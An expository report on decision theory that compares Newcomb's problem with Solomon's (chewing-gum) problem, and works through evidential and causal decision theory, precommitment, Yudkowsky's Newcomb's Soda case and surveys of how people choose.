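# Newcomb-like and Solomon-like problems: precommitment and the right decision

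## Newcomb's problem, Solomon's problem and the two standard theories

Newcomb's problem and Solomon's problem are thought experiments in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what will follow. In Newcomb's problem, someone has predicted your choice and has filled a box or left it empty according to that prediction. In Solomon's problem, an inborn trait both harms you and inclines you toward an act that is itself harmless. An act's effects and the evidence it gives usually favor the same choice, but in both of these problems the act with the better effects is also evidence of something bad.

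Many philosophers therefore hold that the two problems have the same structure, so solving one solves the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) that they differ, because committing in advance to the apparently worse act helps in Newcomb's problem but not in Solomon's.

In this report, a "Newcomb-like problem" is one in which someone has acted on a prediction of your choice. Much of the literature uses "Newcomblike" more broadly. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems*, for instance, applies the word to any problem in which your choice correlates with the outcome other than through its physical consequences, which includes Solomon's problem.

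### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. You face two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record predicted your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected you to take both. You know all of this, and you also know that nothing you do now can change what the box holds.

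| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick laid out the case for each choice in a letter that Martin Gardner printed in his 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. One argument uses expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If you take both boxes, the predictor almost certainly foresaw it, so you will almost certainly get $1,000. If you take only the opaque box, the predictor almost certainly foresaw that too, so you will almost certainly get $1 million. Taking only the opaque box therefore has the higher expected utility and, on this argument, is the right choice.

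The other argument appeals to dominance. An act dominates another if it has the better outcome in every possible state of the world. The million is already in the box or it isn't. Two-boxing gets you $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if it is, and $1,000 rather than nothing if it isn't. Yudkowsky suggests imagining that the opaque box has no back, so a friend standing behind it can see what is inside but cannot signal to you. Whatever she sees, you will leave with $1,000 more if you take both boxes than if you take only the opaque one.

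The two-boxer who follows this second argument expects to find the opaque box empty and to go home with $1,000, but he still thinks he should take both boxes. Many of Gardner's readers took the argument as an attempt to outwit the predictor, and Nozick replied that this makes things too simple.

Dominance reasoning needs some restriction, though, or it licenses bad arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He ignores the fact that studying makes passing more likely. Dominance reasoning is safe only when the states do not depend on the act. "Depend" can mean that the act changes the probability you should assign to the state, or that the act has some causal influence on the state. Studying does both, so the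 student's argument fails on either meaning. The choice of meaning matters in Newcomb's problem, because your choice is excellent evidence about what is in the box but has no influence on it.

Nozick at first formulated the rule in terms of probability: use dominance only where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and otherwise maximise expected utility, using the probability of each state given the act. A good many of Gardner's correspondents arrived at the same idea. They could also point out that the dominance disappears if you divide up the possibilities differently. Take the states to be "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong", and two-boxing pays $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second, against $1,000,000 and $0 for one-boxing. Neither act is now better across the board. (A two-boxer has an answer to this. With the prediction already made,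 whether it turns out right is up to you, so these are states that your act does influence, like the student's passing.)

Nozick then rejected his own rule, and what led him to do so was a problem of the other type.

### Solomon's problem

In Nozick's example, a man knows that his father is either S or T. S carried a dominant gene for a painful disease that kills people in their mid-thirties, and T did not. The gene also inclines people toward behaviour typical of scholars. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic, whether or not he is going to die young. He reasons that choosing the academic life would show that he probably has the gene, whereas choosing baseball would make it likely that T is his father, so he takes up baseball to avoid dying young. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard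 to disagree. The identity of the man's father was settled before his birth, so his choice can change only his estimate of who his father is.

The man reasons correctly by the probability rule, however, because the states are not probabilistically independent of his acts. Nozick concluded that probabilistic dependence alone does not justify setting dominance aside; the act must influence the state.

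Solomon's problem gets its usual name from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). In Yudkowsky's retelling, King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. He knows that rulers are either charismatic or uncharismatic, and that subjects frequently overthrow the uncharismatic ones. Uncharismatic rulers often send for other people's spouses, while charismatic rulers rarely do. But subjects revolt because of uncharismatic rulers' sneaky and ignoble bearing, which these rulers would have whether or not they sent for anyone's spouse. Sending for the woman would therefore give Solomon reason to fear a revolt but would not help cause one.

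This version is flawed because, in real life, a king who takes a subject's wife may well provoke an uprising. A common modern variant, in which smoking is harmless and a gene causes both smoking and cancer, has the same flaw, since smoking does cause cancer. Yudkowsky avoided both for this reason, citing research in which people given a syllogism often chose the common-sense conclusion over the one that follows from the premises. He instead used a case about chewing gum, which is the standard example in the rest of this report.

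Suppose that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't. A second study then finds a gene, CGTA, that makes its carriers highly susceptible to abscesses and also gives them a tendency to chew gum. Sorting people by whether they carry it produces these death rates:

| | Chew gum | Do not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% | 99% |
| Gene absent | 8% | 11% |

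Chewers do better in both rows. Yudkowsky explains that test-tube experiments show saliva from chewing kills the bacteria responsible, and that natural selection may have given the people most at risk a taste for chewing.

To see how bad the news of someone's chewing is, we also need to know how common the gene is among chewers. Let half the population carry it, including 90% of those who chew and 10% of those who abstain. (It follows that half the population chews.) The overall death rates are then:

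- for chewers, 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9%
- for abstainers, 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8%

Yudkowsky puts these overall rates at 90% and 10%, but no weighted average of the figures in his table can produce them. The stipulated shares preserve his story and give overall rates consistent with the table.

So chewers as a group die about four times as often as abstainers, although gum lowers the risk of every person who chews it. This is because most chewers carry the gene and most abstainers don't, and the gene does far more harm than the gum does good. The gene is a common cause of chewing and abscesses, so the two are correlated in the population even though neither causes the other. A friend who heard that you had started chewing gum would have reason to worry about you, but taking the gum away would raise your risk.

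### Evidential and causal decision theory

The disagreement over Newcomb's problem split decision theory into two schools, each with its own formula for the worth of an act. Both formulas average the utilities of the possible outcomes, but they weight them by different probabilities.

Evidential decision theory (EDT), which Richard Jeffrey developed in the 1960s, uses ordinary conditional probabilities. Write A for an act, S₁, S₂ and so on for the possible states of the world, and u for the utility of an outcome. The evidential value of A is

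V(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) · u(A & Sᵢ)

where P(Sᵢ | A) is the probability of the state given that you perform the act. In effect you ask which act you would be happiest to learn that you had done.

For Newcomb's problem, suppose that the predictor has been right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, and count each dollar as one unit of utility. Then

- one-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
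- two-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

and EDT recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. (With these payoffs it would do so for any accuracy above 50.05%, though the predictor's accuracy, and how it comes by it, matter in other ways.)

If survival is worth 1, death 0, and the pleasure of chewing nothing, then the value EDT assigns to an act in the gum problem is your chance of survival given that you do it. Your chance of dying is 80.9% given that you chew and 19.8% given that you abstain, so EDT recommends abstaining. This calculation uses the population's statistics as your own probabilities, and some defenders of EDT deny that a person who knows her own inclinations should reason that way. If she does, however, following EDT means giving up the real protection of chewing to avoid evidence that she is likely to die.

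Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces the conditional probability with one that tracks what the act would bring about. Robert Stalnaker proposed the idea in a letter of 1972 to David Lewis, and Gibbard and Harper worked it out and made it public. Someone weighing a major decision, Gibbard and Harper wrote, should ask of each act what would happen if he performed it. Their theory accordingly uses the probability of a counterfactual. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, describes the change: where EDT asks how probable S is given A, the causal theorist asks how probable it is that S would come about if you did A. With A □→ S as shorthand for "S would come about if you did A", the causal value of an act is

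U(A) = Σᵢ P(A □→ Sᵢ) · u(A & Sᵢ)

In Newcomb's problem the prediction is in the past and your act does not affect it. The probability that the box would be full if you took only that box is therefore just the probability that it is full, and so is the probability that it would be full if you took both. Call this probability q. Then

- one-boxing: q × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

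Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of q, so the comparison doesn't depend on how likely the box is to be full or on the predictor's record.

The gum needs a slightly different version of the formula. Even given your genes, chewing leaves you with only some chance of dying, so there may be no fact about whether you in particular would die if you chewed, just as there may be no fact about how a coin would land if you tossed it. Brian Skyrms got round this by dividing the factors that the agent cannot influence, K₁, K₂ and so on, from the results that he can, C₁, C₂ and so on:

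U(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) Σⱼ P(Cⱼ | Kᵢ & A) · u(Cⱼ & Kᵢ & A)

Lewis's own version is close to this one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the various formulations agree wherever their background assumptions hold. Here the K's are having the gene and lacking it, and the C's are dying and surviving. The important part is P(Kᵢ), which carries no "given A". You enter the calculation with a 50% chance of having the gene and keep that chance whichever act you are considering. The risk of death is then

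- if you chew: 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5%
- if you abstain: 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%

and CDT recommends chewing. The gap of 6.5 percentage points is the average of the protection that gum gives to carriers (10 points) and to everyone else (3 points). Side by side, the two problems look like this:

| | Newcomb's problem | The gum problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fact you cannot alter | Whether the box is full | Whether you have the gene |
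| Dominant act | Take both boxes | Chew |
| Gain from the dominant act | $1,000 either way | 10 points with the gene, 3 without |
| EDT compares | $900,000 with $101,000, and one-boxes | Death rates of 19.8% and 80.9%, and abstains |
| CDT compares | Two payoffs $1,000 apart, and two-boxes | Death rates of 48.5% and 55%, and chews |

Each school can point to a case in which its rival seems to act foolishly. Evidential theorists note that nearly everyone who took one box is a millionaire and almost no one who took both is, and they find it odd to call a habit rational when it leaves people poor. Causal theorists answer that the predictor deliberately rewards irrationality, much as an eccentric might pay a million dollars to anyone who believes that the sky is green. The prize would not show that the belief is true. They point in turn to the gum case, in which the evidential agent runs a needless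 risk.

### Nozick's question

Nozick reported that his friends and students divided almost evenly over Newcomb's problem. He added that each half thought the other was just being silly, a remark quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*. Nozick favoured two-boxing, but of the first 148 readers to write to *Scientific American*, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. The rest proposed to cheat or thought the set-up was impossible.

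More professional philosophers favor two-boxing than one-boxing, but neither view has a majority. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report a survey from late 2020 in which 39.0% accepted or leaned toward two-boxing, 31.2% accepted or leaned toward one-boxing, and about 30% gave some other answer. Those percentages cover 1,071 people. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, another 714, two-fifths of everyone who completed the survey, skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Decision theorists were much less divided. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73% of the 48 who answered chose two boxes and 21% chose one. That is a small group, and its training includes learning the arguments for CDT, so its preference for two-boxing could reflect either expertise or schooling.

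The survey had no question about Solomon's problem. One would have been useful for identifying people who would take one box and also chew the gum, a pair of answers that neither standard theory allows on the plain reading. Yet many people drawn to one-boxing would presumably agree with Nozick that the man who took up baseball to escape his genes was reasoning badly.

Nozick asked these people what justifies following dominance when the hidden fact is a gene but not when it is the contents of a box. In both cases, one act is better whatever the hidden fact is, and the choice is evidence about that fact but does not influence it.

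Nozick did not think that asking one-boxers to name a relevant difference between the cases settled the matter in favour of two-boxing. In the 1969 essay he granted that dominance is at the very least less clearly right for the boxes than for the genes, and he warned against forcing a decision in an unclear case by producing a similar case that is clear. Even if one-boxers can't name a relevant difference, one case seems obvious and the other doesn't, and whatever explains this might also be a reason to decide them differently. In the letter that Gardner printed five years later, he said explicitly that anyone who argues from the parallel must explain why Newcomb's problem is the harder of the two, and that the explanation must not itself be a reason for choosing differently.

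Most two-boxers have answered that Newcomb's problem and Solomon's problem do not differ. Gibbard and Harper remarked in passing that Newcomb's paradox "has the same structure as the case of Solomon". One reason to agree is Nozick's suggestion that the predictor might work by measuring the state of your brain. If so, your brain's earlier state causes both the prediction and your choice, just as the gene causes both the abscesses and the chewing, and Newcomb's problem becomes another case of a common cause. Every input to CDT's formula in one problem has a counterpart in the other. On this view, if people still feel a difference, that is only a fact about their psychology.

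A causal theorist can reasonably stop there. But the argument is weaker as an answer to the one-boxer, because it treats two problems as the same when they agree in the respects that CDT uses, and the one-boxer disputes that only those respects matter. The problems differ in at least one visible way, which Nozick noticed when he conceded that his inheritance case may seem to lack a certain self-reference. The predictor decides whether to fill the box based on what it thinks you will choose in this very problem, whereas the gene harms its carriers whatever they choose about gum. This difference may or may not affect what you should do. Yudkowsky thinks it does. His argument begins from a point he expects causal theorists to accept, that an agent who could bind herself before the predictor acted would have reason to do so, while an agent with the gene would not.

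## What committing in advance changes in each problem

Yudkowsky's argument needs an agent who cannot go back on a resolution. He imagines that people surrounded by chocolate-chip cookies have evolved, or engineered into themselves, a capacity for sticking to diets. Once they resolve to do something, they do it, with no chance to reconsider. A causal decision theorist with this capacity is told that in a week she will face either Newcomb's problem or the gum problem.

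If she is going to face Newcomb's problem, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The predictor has not examined her yet, so what she does now can affect what it finds.
2. It predicts people who have bound themselves as easily as it predicts people who are still undecided.
3. Binding herself now to take only the opaque box will therefore very probably cause the predictor to put the million in it.
4. CDT tells an agent to choose the act with the best effects, and making a resolution is an act. CDT therefore recommends that she bind herself to one box.

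With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, binding herself to one box is worth $900,000 in expectation, and binding herself to both is worth $101,000. EDT assigns the same values to the two choices when she is already standing in front of the boxes. CDT assigns them a week earlier, because her resolution is then evidence about the box only through its influence on what the box contains.

Once the million is in place, she would rather have $1,001,000, and Yudkowsky expects her to look wistfully at the other box. But the resolution costs her only $1,000 and gives her a far better chance of a million, provided she makes it before the predictor makes its prediction.

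In the gum problem, step 3 has no counterpart, because resolving never to chew gum doesn't change her genes. Under CDT, each commitment therefore carries the same risk of death as the act itself, 55% for abstaining and 48.5% for chewing. Committing to avoid gum would only deprive her of its protection, and committing to chew it would change nothing, because she was going to chew it anyway.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use a Solomon-like problem that is the smoking variant with an arterial lesion in place of the gene. They argue that a causal agent would accept a binding commitment to one-box, because it raises her chance of getting the million, but would turn down a binding commitment not to smoke, because it would not improve her chance of survival.

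Causal theorists have little reason to dispute that committing in advance can help in Newcomb's problem. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues for taking both boxes whenever the predictor works by ordinary means, but he stipulates that people have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. He points out that earlier thinking might influence the prediction, in which case EDT and CDT would no longer have to disagree. If he is right, the agent does not need an unbreakable resolution, because an ordinary change of mind before the predictor examines them could also lead it to fill the opaque box.

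Causal theorists can dispute how much follows. Resolving on Monday and choosing on Friday are two acts with different effects, and CDT assesses each by its effects. Insurance is worth buying before a fire but not after it, and nobody thinks this shows a fault in how people value insurance. Yudkowsky himself calls the argument preliminary, and at this stage he claims only that the two problems differ in structure, even from a causal agent's point of view. His further charge that CDT is dynamically inconsistent needs another premise, about when two decisions count as the same.

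### Whether she can commit, whether it helps and whether she needs to

Three questions about a commitment are easily confused: whether the agent can make it, whether making it changes the outcome, and whether she needs it to get that outcome.

An agent with a weak will may be unable to commit in advance at all, and one who first hears of Newcomb's problem with the boxes in front of her can commit only when it is too late to matter. Neither obstacle is specific to Newcomb's problem or to Solomon's. In Solomon's problem, a person worried about throat abscesses can swear off gum, sign a contract and leave a deposit with a friend. She can do this even though her genes are already there, but she gains nothing by it.

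A commitment changes the outcome only if it can influence whatever settles the payoff. In Newcomb's problem, that influence runs through what the predictor examines. Neal discusses a game-show vignette by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle called Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. Cassandra apparently knows what philosophy students tend to do, and she leaves the box empty. If this contestant had bound herself the night before to take one box, and Cassandra went only by her answer, the box would still have been empty. To change the prediction, a commitment must therefore come early enough and also affect something the predictor bases its prediction on.

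Whether the agent needs to commit depends on what she would do otherwise. An evidential agent will take one box when the time comes, and a good predictor will expect her to, so she expects $900,000 without committing. Any fee she paid for a commitment would be wasted. Without a commitment, a causal agent will take both boxes and expects only $101,000. By her own calculation in advance, she should be willing to give up as much as $799,000 of her expected winnings to be bound to take one box.

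### Newcomb's Soda

So far it is CDT whose advice changes with time. Yudkowsky devised a case, Newcomb's Soda, in which the same thing happens to EDT.

You are about to take part in a double-blind clinical trial. A pseudo-random algorithm gives half of the participants Chocolate Soda and the other half Vanilla Soda. Chocolate Soda produces a strong desire for chocolate ice cream, and Vanilla Soda produces a strong desire for vanilla. The desire is subconscious, so you cannot detect it by introspection. (If you could feel it, you might already know which soda you drank, and then you would learn nothing more from your choice.) After drinking the soda, you choose one of the two ice creams. When the study ends, everyone who drank Chocolate Soda receives $1,000,000, and everyone who ate vanilla ice cream receives $1,000.

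| | You drank Chocolate Soda | You drank Vanilla Soda |
|---|---|---|
| You eat chocolate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You eat vanilla | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the four payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with choosing vanilla corresponding to taking both boxes. You also know that 90% of earlier participants who chose chocolate had drunk Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk Vanilla Soda. Since the sodas were split evenly, each soda led 90% of its drinkers to choose the matching ice cream.

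Once you are in the room, EDT treats your choice as evidence about what you drank:

- chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- vanilla: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

An evidential agent therefore eats chocolate. Now suppose that she can bind herself to a flavour before anyone hands her a soda. The algorithm takes no notice of her commitment, so she has an even chance of each soda whichever flavour she commits to:

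- committing to chocolate: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000
- committing to vanilla: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

She commits to vanilla. A causal agent uses the second pair of figures at both times, because she puts the chance that she drank Chocolate Soda at 50% whichever ice cream she chooses. She eats vanilla without needing to commit in advance.

If 1,000 people commit to vanilla in advance, the algorithm still gives about 500 of them Chocolate Soda, and those 500 receive the million. The soda had no influence on their choice of ice cream, so that choice is not evidence of which soda they drank. Although 90% of vanilla eaters drank Vanilla Soda, that figure describes people whose soda was already influencing them when they chose, so it does not apply to people who committed beforehand.

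The evidential agent now has the trouble that the causal agent had with the boxes. She expects to eat chocolate if left free, she thinks in advance that this would be worse, and she would pay to prevent it. She would pay much less, though. Her commitment is worth $1,000 to her, while the causal agent's was worth $799,000. (An agent who knows that she will reason her way to chocolate whichever soda she drinks may also wonder why her choice should tell her anything. Defenders of EDT make a good deal of this point.)

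### When the common cause arrives

Yudkowsky says the soda problem has the same structure as Solomon's problem, except that the common cause is a drink you will soon have instead of a gene you have had since birth. This difference in timing doesn't matter for a causal agent, but it matters a lot for an evidential agent, which is why the argument needs the soda problem.

People have their genes before they can make any commitment. If CGTA influences whether people chew gum, it may also influence whether they resolve not to, in which case even a resolution made in childhood is evidence about the gene. Suppose people who commit early carry the gene in the same proportions as people who make the same choice later. An evidential agent then uses the same death rates for the commitments as for the acts, 19.8% for abstaining and 80.9% for chewing, so she commits to abstaining, just as she would choose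 to abstain later.

Whether the gene influences early resolutions depends on how it works, which the story doesn't specify. If it only makes gum taste wonderful, the resolution of a ten-year-old who has never tried gum is little evidence of whether she has the gene. If it acts through temperament, her resolution could be as strong evidence as her later choice. The soda problem avoids this doubt because the algorithm assigns the soda after the commitment and independently of it.

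Yudkowsky says that EDT and CDT agree on the best commitment in both Newcomb's problem and Solomon's problem, and that this agreement is evidence of a structural difference between the two problems. He is right if the soda case is the Solomon-like problem. In the gum case, the two theories may disagree about what to commit to, and only the CDT half of his argument is secure.

The timing of the common cause matters just as much in problems with boxes. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor goes by the agent's genes. Committing to one box at any time after birth has no effect on this prediction, so CDT recommends two-boxing both in advance and at the time of choice, while EDT recommends one-boxing throughout. In *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, Oesterheld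 poses a similar case in which most two-boxers carry a certain gene. The predictor looks at your DNA and leaves the million-dollar box empty if it finds the gene. *Did EDT get it right all along?* objects that Oesterheld does not specify how the gene and the choice come to be correlated, which makes it doubtful whether the case belongs with the medical ones. The objection is fair, because the source of the correlation affects what an evidential agent should infer. For a causal agent, though, the case is Solomon-like however the correlation arises, because committing to one box gains her nothing, even though the setup has Newcomb's predictor and boxes.

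The table below shows what each theory recommends at each time. For the gum problem, it assumes that the gene influences early commitments as much as it influences later choices.

| | Newcomb's problem | The gum problem | Newcomb's Soda |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, in advance | One box | Chew | Vanilla |
| CDT, at the time | Both boxes | Chew | Vanilla |
| EDT, in advance | One box | Abstain | Vanilla |
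| EDT, at the time | One box | Abstain | Chocolate |

An agent who follows causal decision theory would commit in advance to taking one box, chewing the gum and eating vanilla, but neither causal nor evidential decision theory recommends all three acts at the time of choice.

### Whether the correlation survives

In each of these cases, the act is correlated with the outcome among people who decide on the day. The same test applies to every case, which is whether that correlation also holds among people who committed to an act in advance.

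A gene can influence what people commit to and distort the result, so we can imagine that a coin decides the commitments of 2,000 people. Before the predictor or the trial's algorithm does anything, 1,000 of them are bound to one act and 1,000 to the other.

- In Newcomb's problem, the predictor examines them after the toss and is right about 90% of each group. About 900 of the one-boxers find the million, and about 100 of the two-boxers do. The correlation is as strong as ever.
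- In Newcomb's Soda, about 500 people in each group drink Chocolate Soda and receive the million. The correlation has gone.
- In the gum problem, half of each group carries the gene. About 550 abstainers die, and about 485 chewers. Chewing now goes with survival, because the coin has evened out the gene and only the gum's own effect remains.
- With a predictor that reads genes, the coin changes nobody's DNA, so the million turns up equally often in both groups.

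The test sorts the problems as Yudkowsky wants, and it also shows that the two kinds of problem are not distinguished by whether they involve boxes or medicine. But a causal theorist can also use the test to support her own view. If the coin is tossed after the predictor has filled the boxes, and the predictor can't foresee coin tosses, the correlation vanishes from Newcomb's problem too. One-boxers and two-boxers then find the million equally often, and each two-boxer leaves with an extra $1,000.

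One-boxers can reply that the predictor was good at predicting how people think the problem through, and this late toss replaces that thinking. Nozick ruled out such a toss by stipulating, as Neal notes, that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who chooses at random. The two sides then disagree about which trial is relevant to a person who has made no commitment and is now deciding. The early toss measures what a commitment would have done for her, and a causal theorist will say that it is too late for her to make one.

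### What people choose

Yudkowsky suspected that many people with no training in decision theory would take one box and eat vanilla. He then tried both problems on four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem, using a figure of 90% in each. One took both boxes and ate vanilla. The other three took one box, and he then gave them the soda problem. Two chose vanilla at once, and one said chocolate, then asked to reconsider and changed to vanilla. Two of the three one-boxers thought their two answers were perfectly consistent. The third felt that something was wrong but kept both answers.

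Four people are too few to estimate anything, as Yudkowsky more or less admits, and these four were friends of the man asking, who had a view about the answer. The three one-boxers also heard the problems in the same order. But the poll does show that some people give this pair of answers, so we can't infer that a person who takes one box is an evidential agent, even though evidential agents take one box. Yudkowsky thinks people in the debate have made this mistake ever since Nozick's first paper.

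Nozick himself later offered an explanation of people who take one box and yet chew the gum. On the proposal he made in 1993, as Yudkowsky reports it, people weigh both kinds of expected utility. With V for the evidential value of an act, U for its causal value, and w for the weight (between 0 and 1) that a person gives to the evidential side, the combined value is

W(A) = w · V(A) + (1 − w) · U(A)

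In Newcomb's problem the evidential values favour one box by $799,000 and the causal values favour two boxes by $1,000. If w is the weight given to the evidential values, one-boxing wins when 799,000w is greater than 1,000(1 − w), which means w must be above 1/800, or 0.125%. In the gum problem the evidential values favour abstaining by 61.1 percentage points of risk and the causal values favour chewing by 6.5, so chewing wins when w is below about 9.6%. Anyone whose w lies between 0.125% and about 9.6% will take one box and chew the gum, as Nozick's explanation requires.

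The soda problem defeats this proposal because no fixed weight makes a person both take one box and eat vanilla. The evidential values favour chocolate by $799,000 and the causal values favour vanilla by $1,000, so the threshold weight is 1/800, the same as for taking one box. A defender could let the weight change between problems, but he would have to explain why it changes, which is Nozick's original question. The arithmetic is correct, but as evidence of how people actually think, the objection relies on three of Yudkowsky's friends.

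The larger experiments that *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes concern only Newcomb's problem. In 1979, MacCrimmon and Larson found that 17 of 19 people would take one box. In 1992, Shafir and Tversky made the predictor a computer program to discourage people from thinking their choice might affect the past, and 26 of 40 still took one box.

The paper also reports two experiments in which a game-show host offers you $1,000, and a machine has already paid a million into your bank account if it predicted that you would refuse. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people refused the $1,000, which is equivalent to one-boxing. In the second, 61 of 92 accepted it. The second version added a sentence explaining that the machine collected its information before the show, and its comprehension questions covered cases in which the machine is wrong as well as cases in which it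 is right. The experimenters also recruited people through a different website. In each experiment they discarded about 71% of the people they recruited, mostly based on attention checks and comprehension questions, so neither result is a good estimate of what the public would do. But the majority reversed after these small changes, which is a reason to be cautious about a poll in which one man described the problem to his friends.

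These experiments also suggest that two-boxers are not always causal decision theorists, just as the example of Yudkowsky's friends suggests that one-boxers are not always evidential decision theorists. The experimenters asked people to imagine waking up with no memory of their choice. A causal decision theorist would accept the $1,000 but would still rather learn that she had refused it, since people who refuse are nearly always rich. Of the 61 people in the second experiment who accepted the money, 56 said they would rather learn that they had accepted it.

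The paper's explanation of one-boxing competes with Yudkowsky's. According to the paper, people take one box mainly because they tacitly assume that their choice causally affects where the money is, perhaps because they treat any very strong correlation as causal. A mysterious predictor encourages that assumption, but a soda they drank a few minutes ago may not, even with a figure of 90% attached. Someone who made the assumption about the boxes but not about the soda could reason causally in both problems, take one box and eat vanilla. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to give the same people both problems, explain the predictor's method as plainly as the soda's, and ask about all four outcomes in each.

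## Kinds of commitment and the agent who is too late to make one

The way an agent commits to a later act starts to matter when we ask what she should do if she never had the chance to commit. This is because some kinds of commitment leave her nothing to decide when the time comes, while others leave her a decision that she still needs a reason for.

### Ropes, binding, resolve and rewriting

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens and knew that their song would make him want to steer toward them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. When the song began, he still wanted to go, but the rope stopped him. Decision theorists call someone who plans around his own later preferences a "sophisticated chooser". The philosopher Edward McClennen, whose work Yudkowsky draws on, observed that sophisticated choosers have to settle for second best, because ropes, contracts and deposits all require resources.

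In 2004 Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne described an ability to commit oneself without physical restraint, which they called binding. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz explains that an agent who binds herself in effect turns her future self into an automaton that is sure to carry out the plan.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, points out that binding could mean gaining either extra willpower or an extra option. Willpower is no use to an agent who chooses by a standard theory at every step. If the theory recommends each step of a plan, she would have followed the plan anyway, and if it forbids a step, she stops following the theory when she takes that step. An extra option is more useful because it is a single act that leads directly to the plan's outcome, so she can choose it today, by her usual theory, for its good effects.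 Meacham concludes that Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne must have meant the extra option, since they say that binding makes agents who follow standard decision theory better off.

McClennen preferred what he called resolute choice. A resolute agent remains free to change her mind but does what she planned because she planned it, so she doesn't have to spend resources on binding herself. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, describes ordinary decisions about the future in similar terms. On his account, such a decision has rational authority over the later act, and the person who carries it out is in control of her conduct, unlike Schwarz's automaton.

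Lastly, an agent might rewrite her decision procedure. She still decides when the time comes, but by a different rule. In Yudkowsky's example, a program with access to its own source code adds an exception for Newcomb's problem to its general rule for choosing.

### Changing oneself and influencing others

People usually commit because they expect their preferences to change. Ulysses is the famous example, and the Allais paradox, a 1950s puzzle about gambles, is a numerical one. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, although these are the same two gambles, each with a 34% chance of getting to play.

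In Yudkowsky's version of the puzzle, a die roll at noon ends the game with probability 66%. If the game continues, a switch determines at 12:05 which of the original two gambles the player gets. Before noon, she pays a penny to set the switch to the $2,500 gamble. After noon, if the game is still on, she pays another penny to set it back to the certain $2,400. Nobody else responds to what she does. A private resolution to leave the switch alone would save her money.

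McClennen's two-player game gives an agent a different reason to commit. Row moves first and Column second, and each cell shows Row's payoff followed by Column's.

| | Column plays No-U | Column plays U |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays No-D | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays D | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better with U whatever Row has done. Row foresees this and plays D, which gives Row 2 rather than 1. Each ends up with 2, though both would prefer the top-left outcome, where Row gets 4 and Column gets 3. Suppose Column can give up 0.2 of its payoff to rule out playing U. If Row knows Column has done this, Row plays No-D, and Column ends up with 2.8 instead of 2.

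Column's preferences never change, and Column would rather have 4 than 3 both before the game and when moving. Column commits in order to change what Row does, so a commitment that Row doesn't know about is worse than none. Row plays D, and Column, stuck with No-U, gets 1, the lowest payoff in the table. Yudkowsky suggests that Column would be wiser to make a conditional commitment to play No-U only if Row plays No-D. If Row then doubts the commitment and plays D, Column can still play U and get 2.

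In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent is in Column's position. She prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 both when she commits and when she chooses, and she commits because the predictor will respond to her commitment. Her one advantage over Column is that a good predictor can detect a resolution she has told nobody about. In the gum problem, she has neither reason to commit to abstaining, because she doesn't expect to change her mind about wanting to live and a gene doesn't respond to commitments.

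### Warned, unwarned and too late

In the previous section's case, an agent learns about Newcomb's problem before the predictor examines her. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that she should commit to one box if she can. But he denies that she will then choose one box, because when the time comes she will "blindly execute the plan". On his view, a rational agent might end up one-boxing but can't rationally decide to. A two-boxer can therefore accept that a perfectly rational person might take one box and get the million, and still hold that the right choice is to take both.

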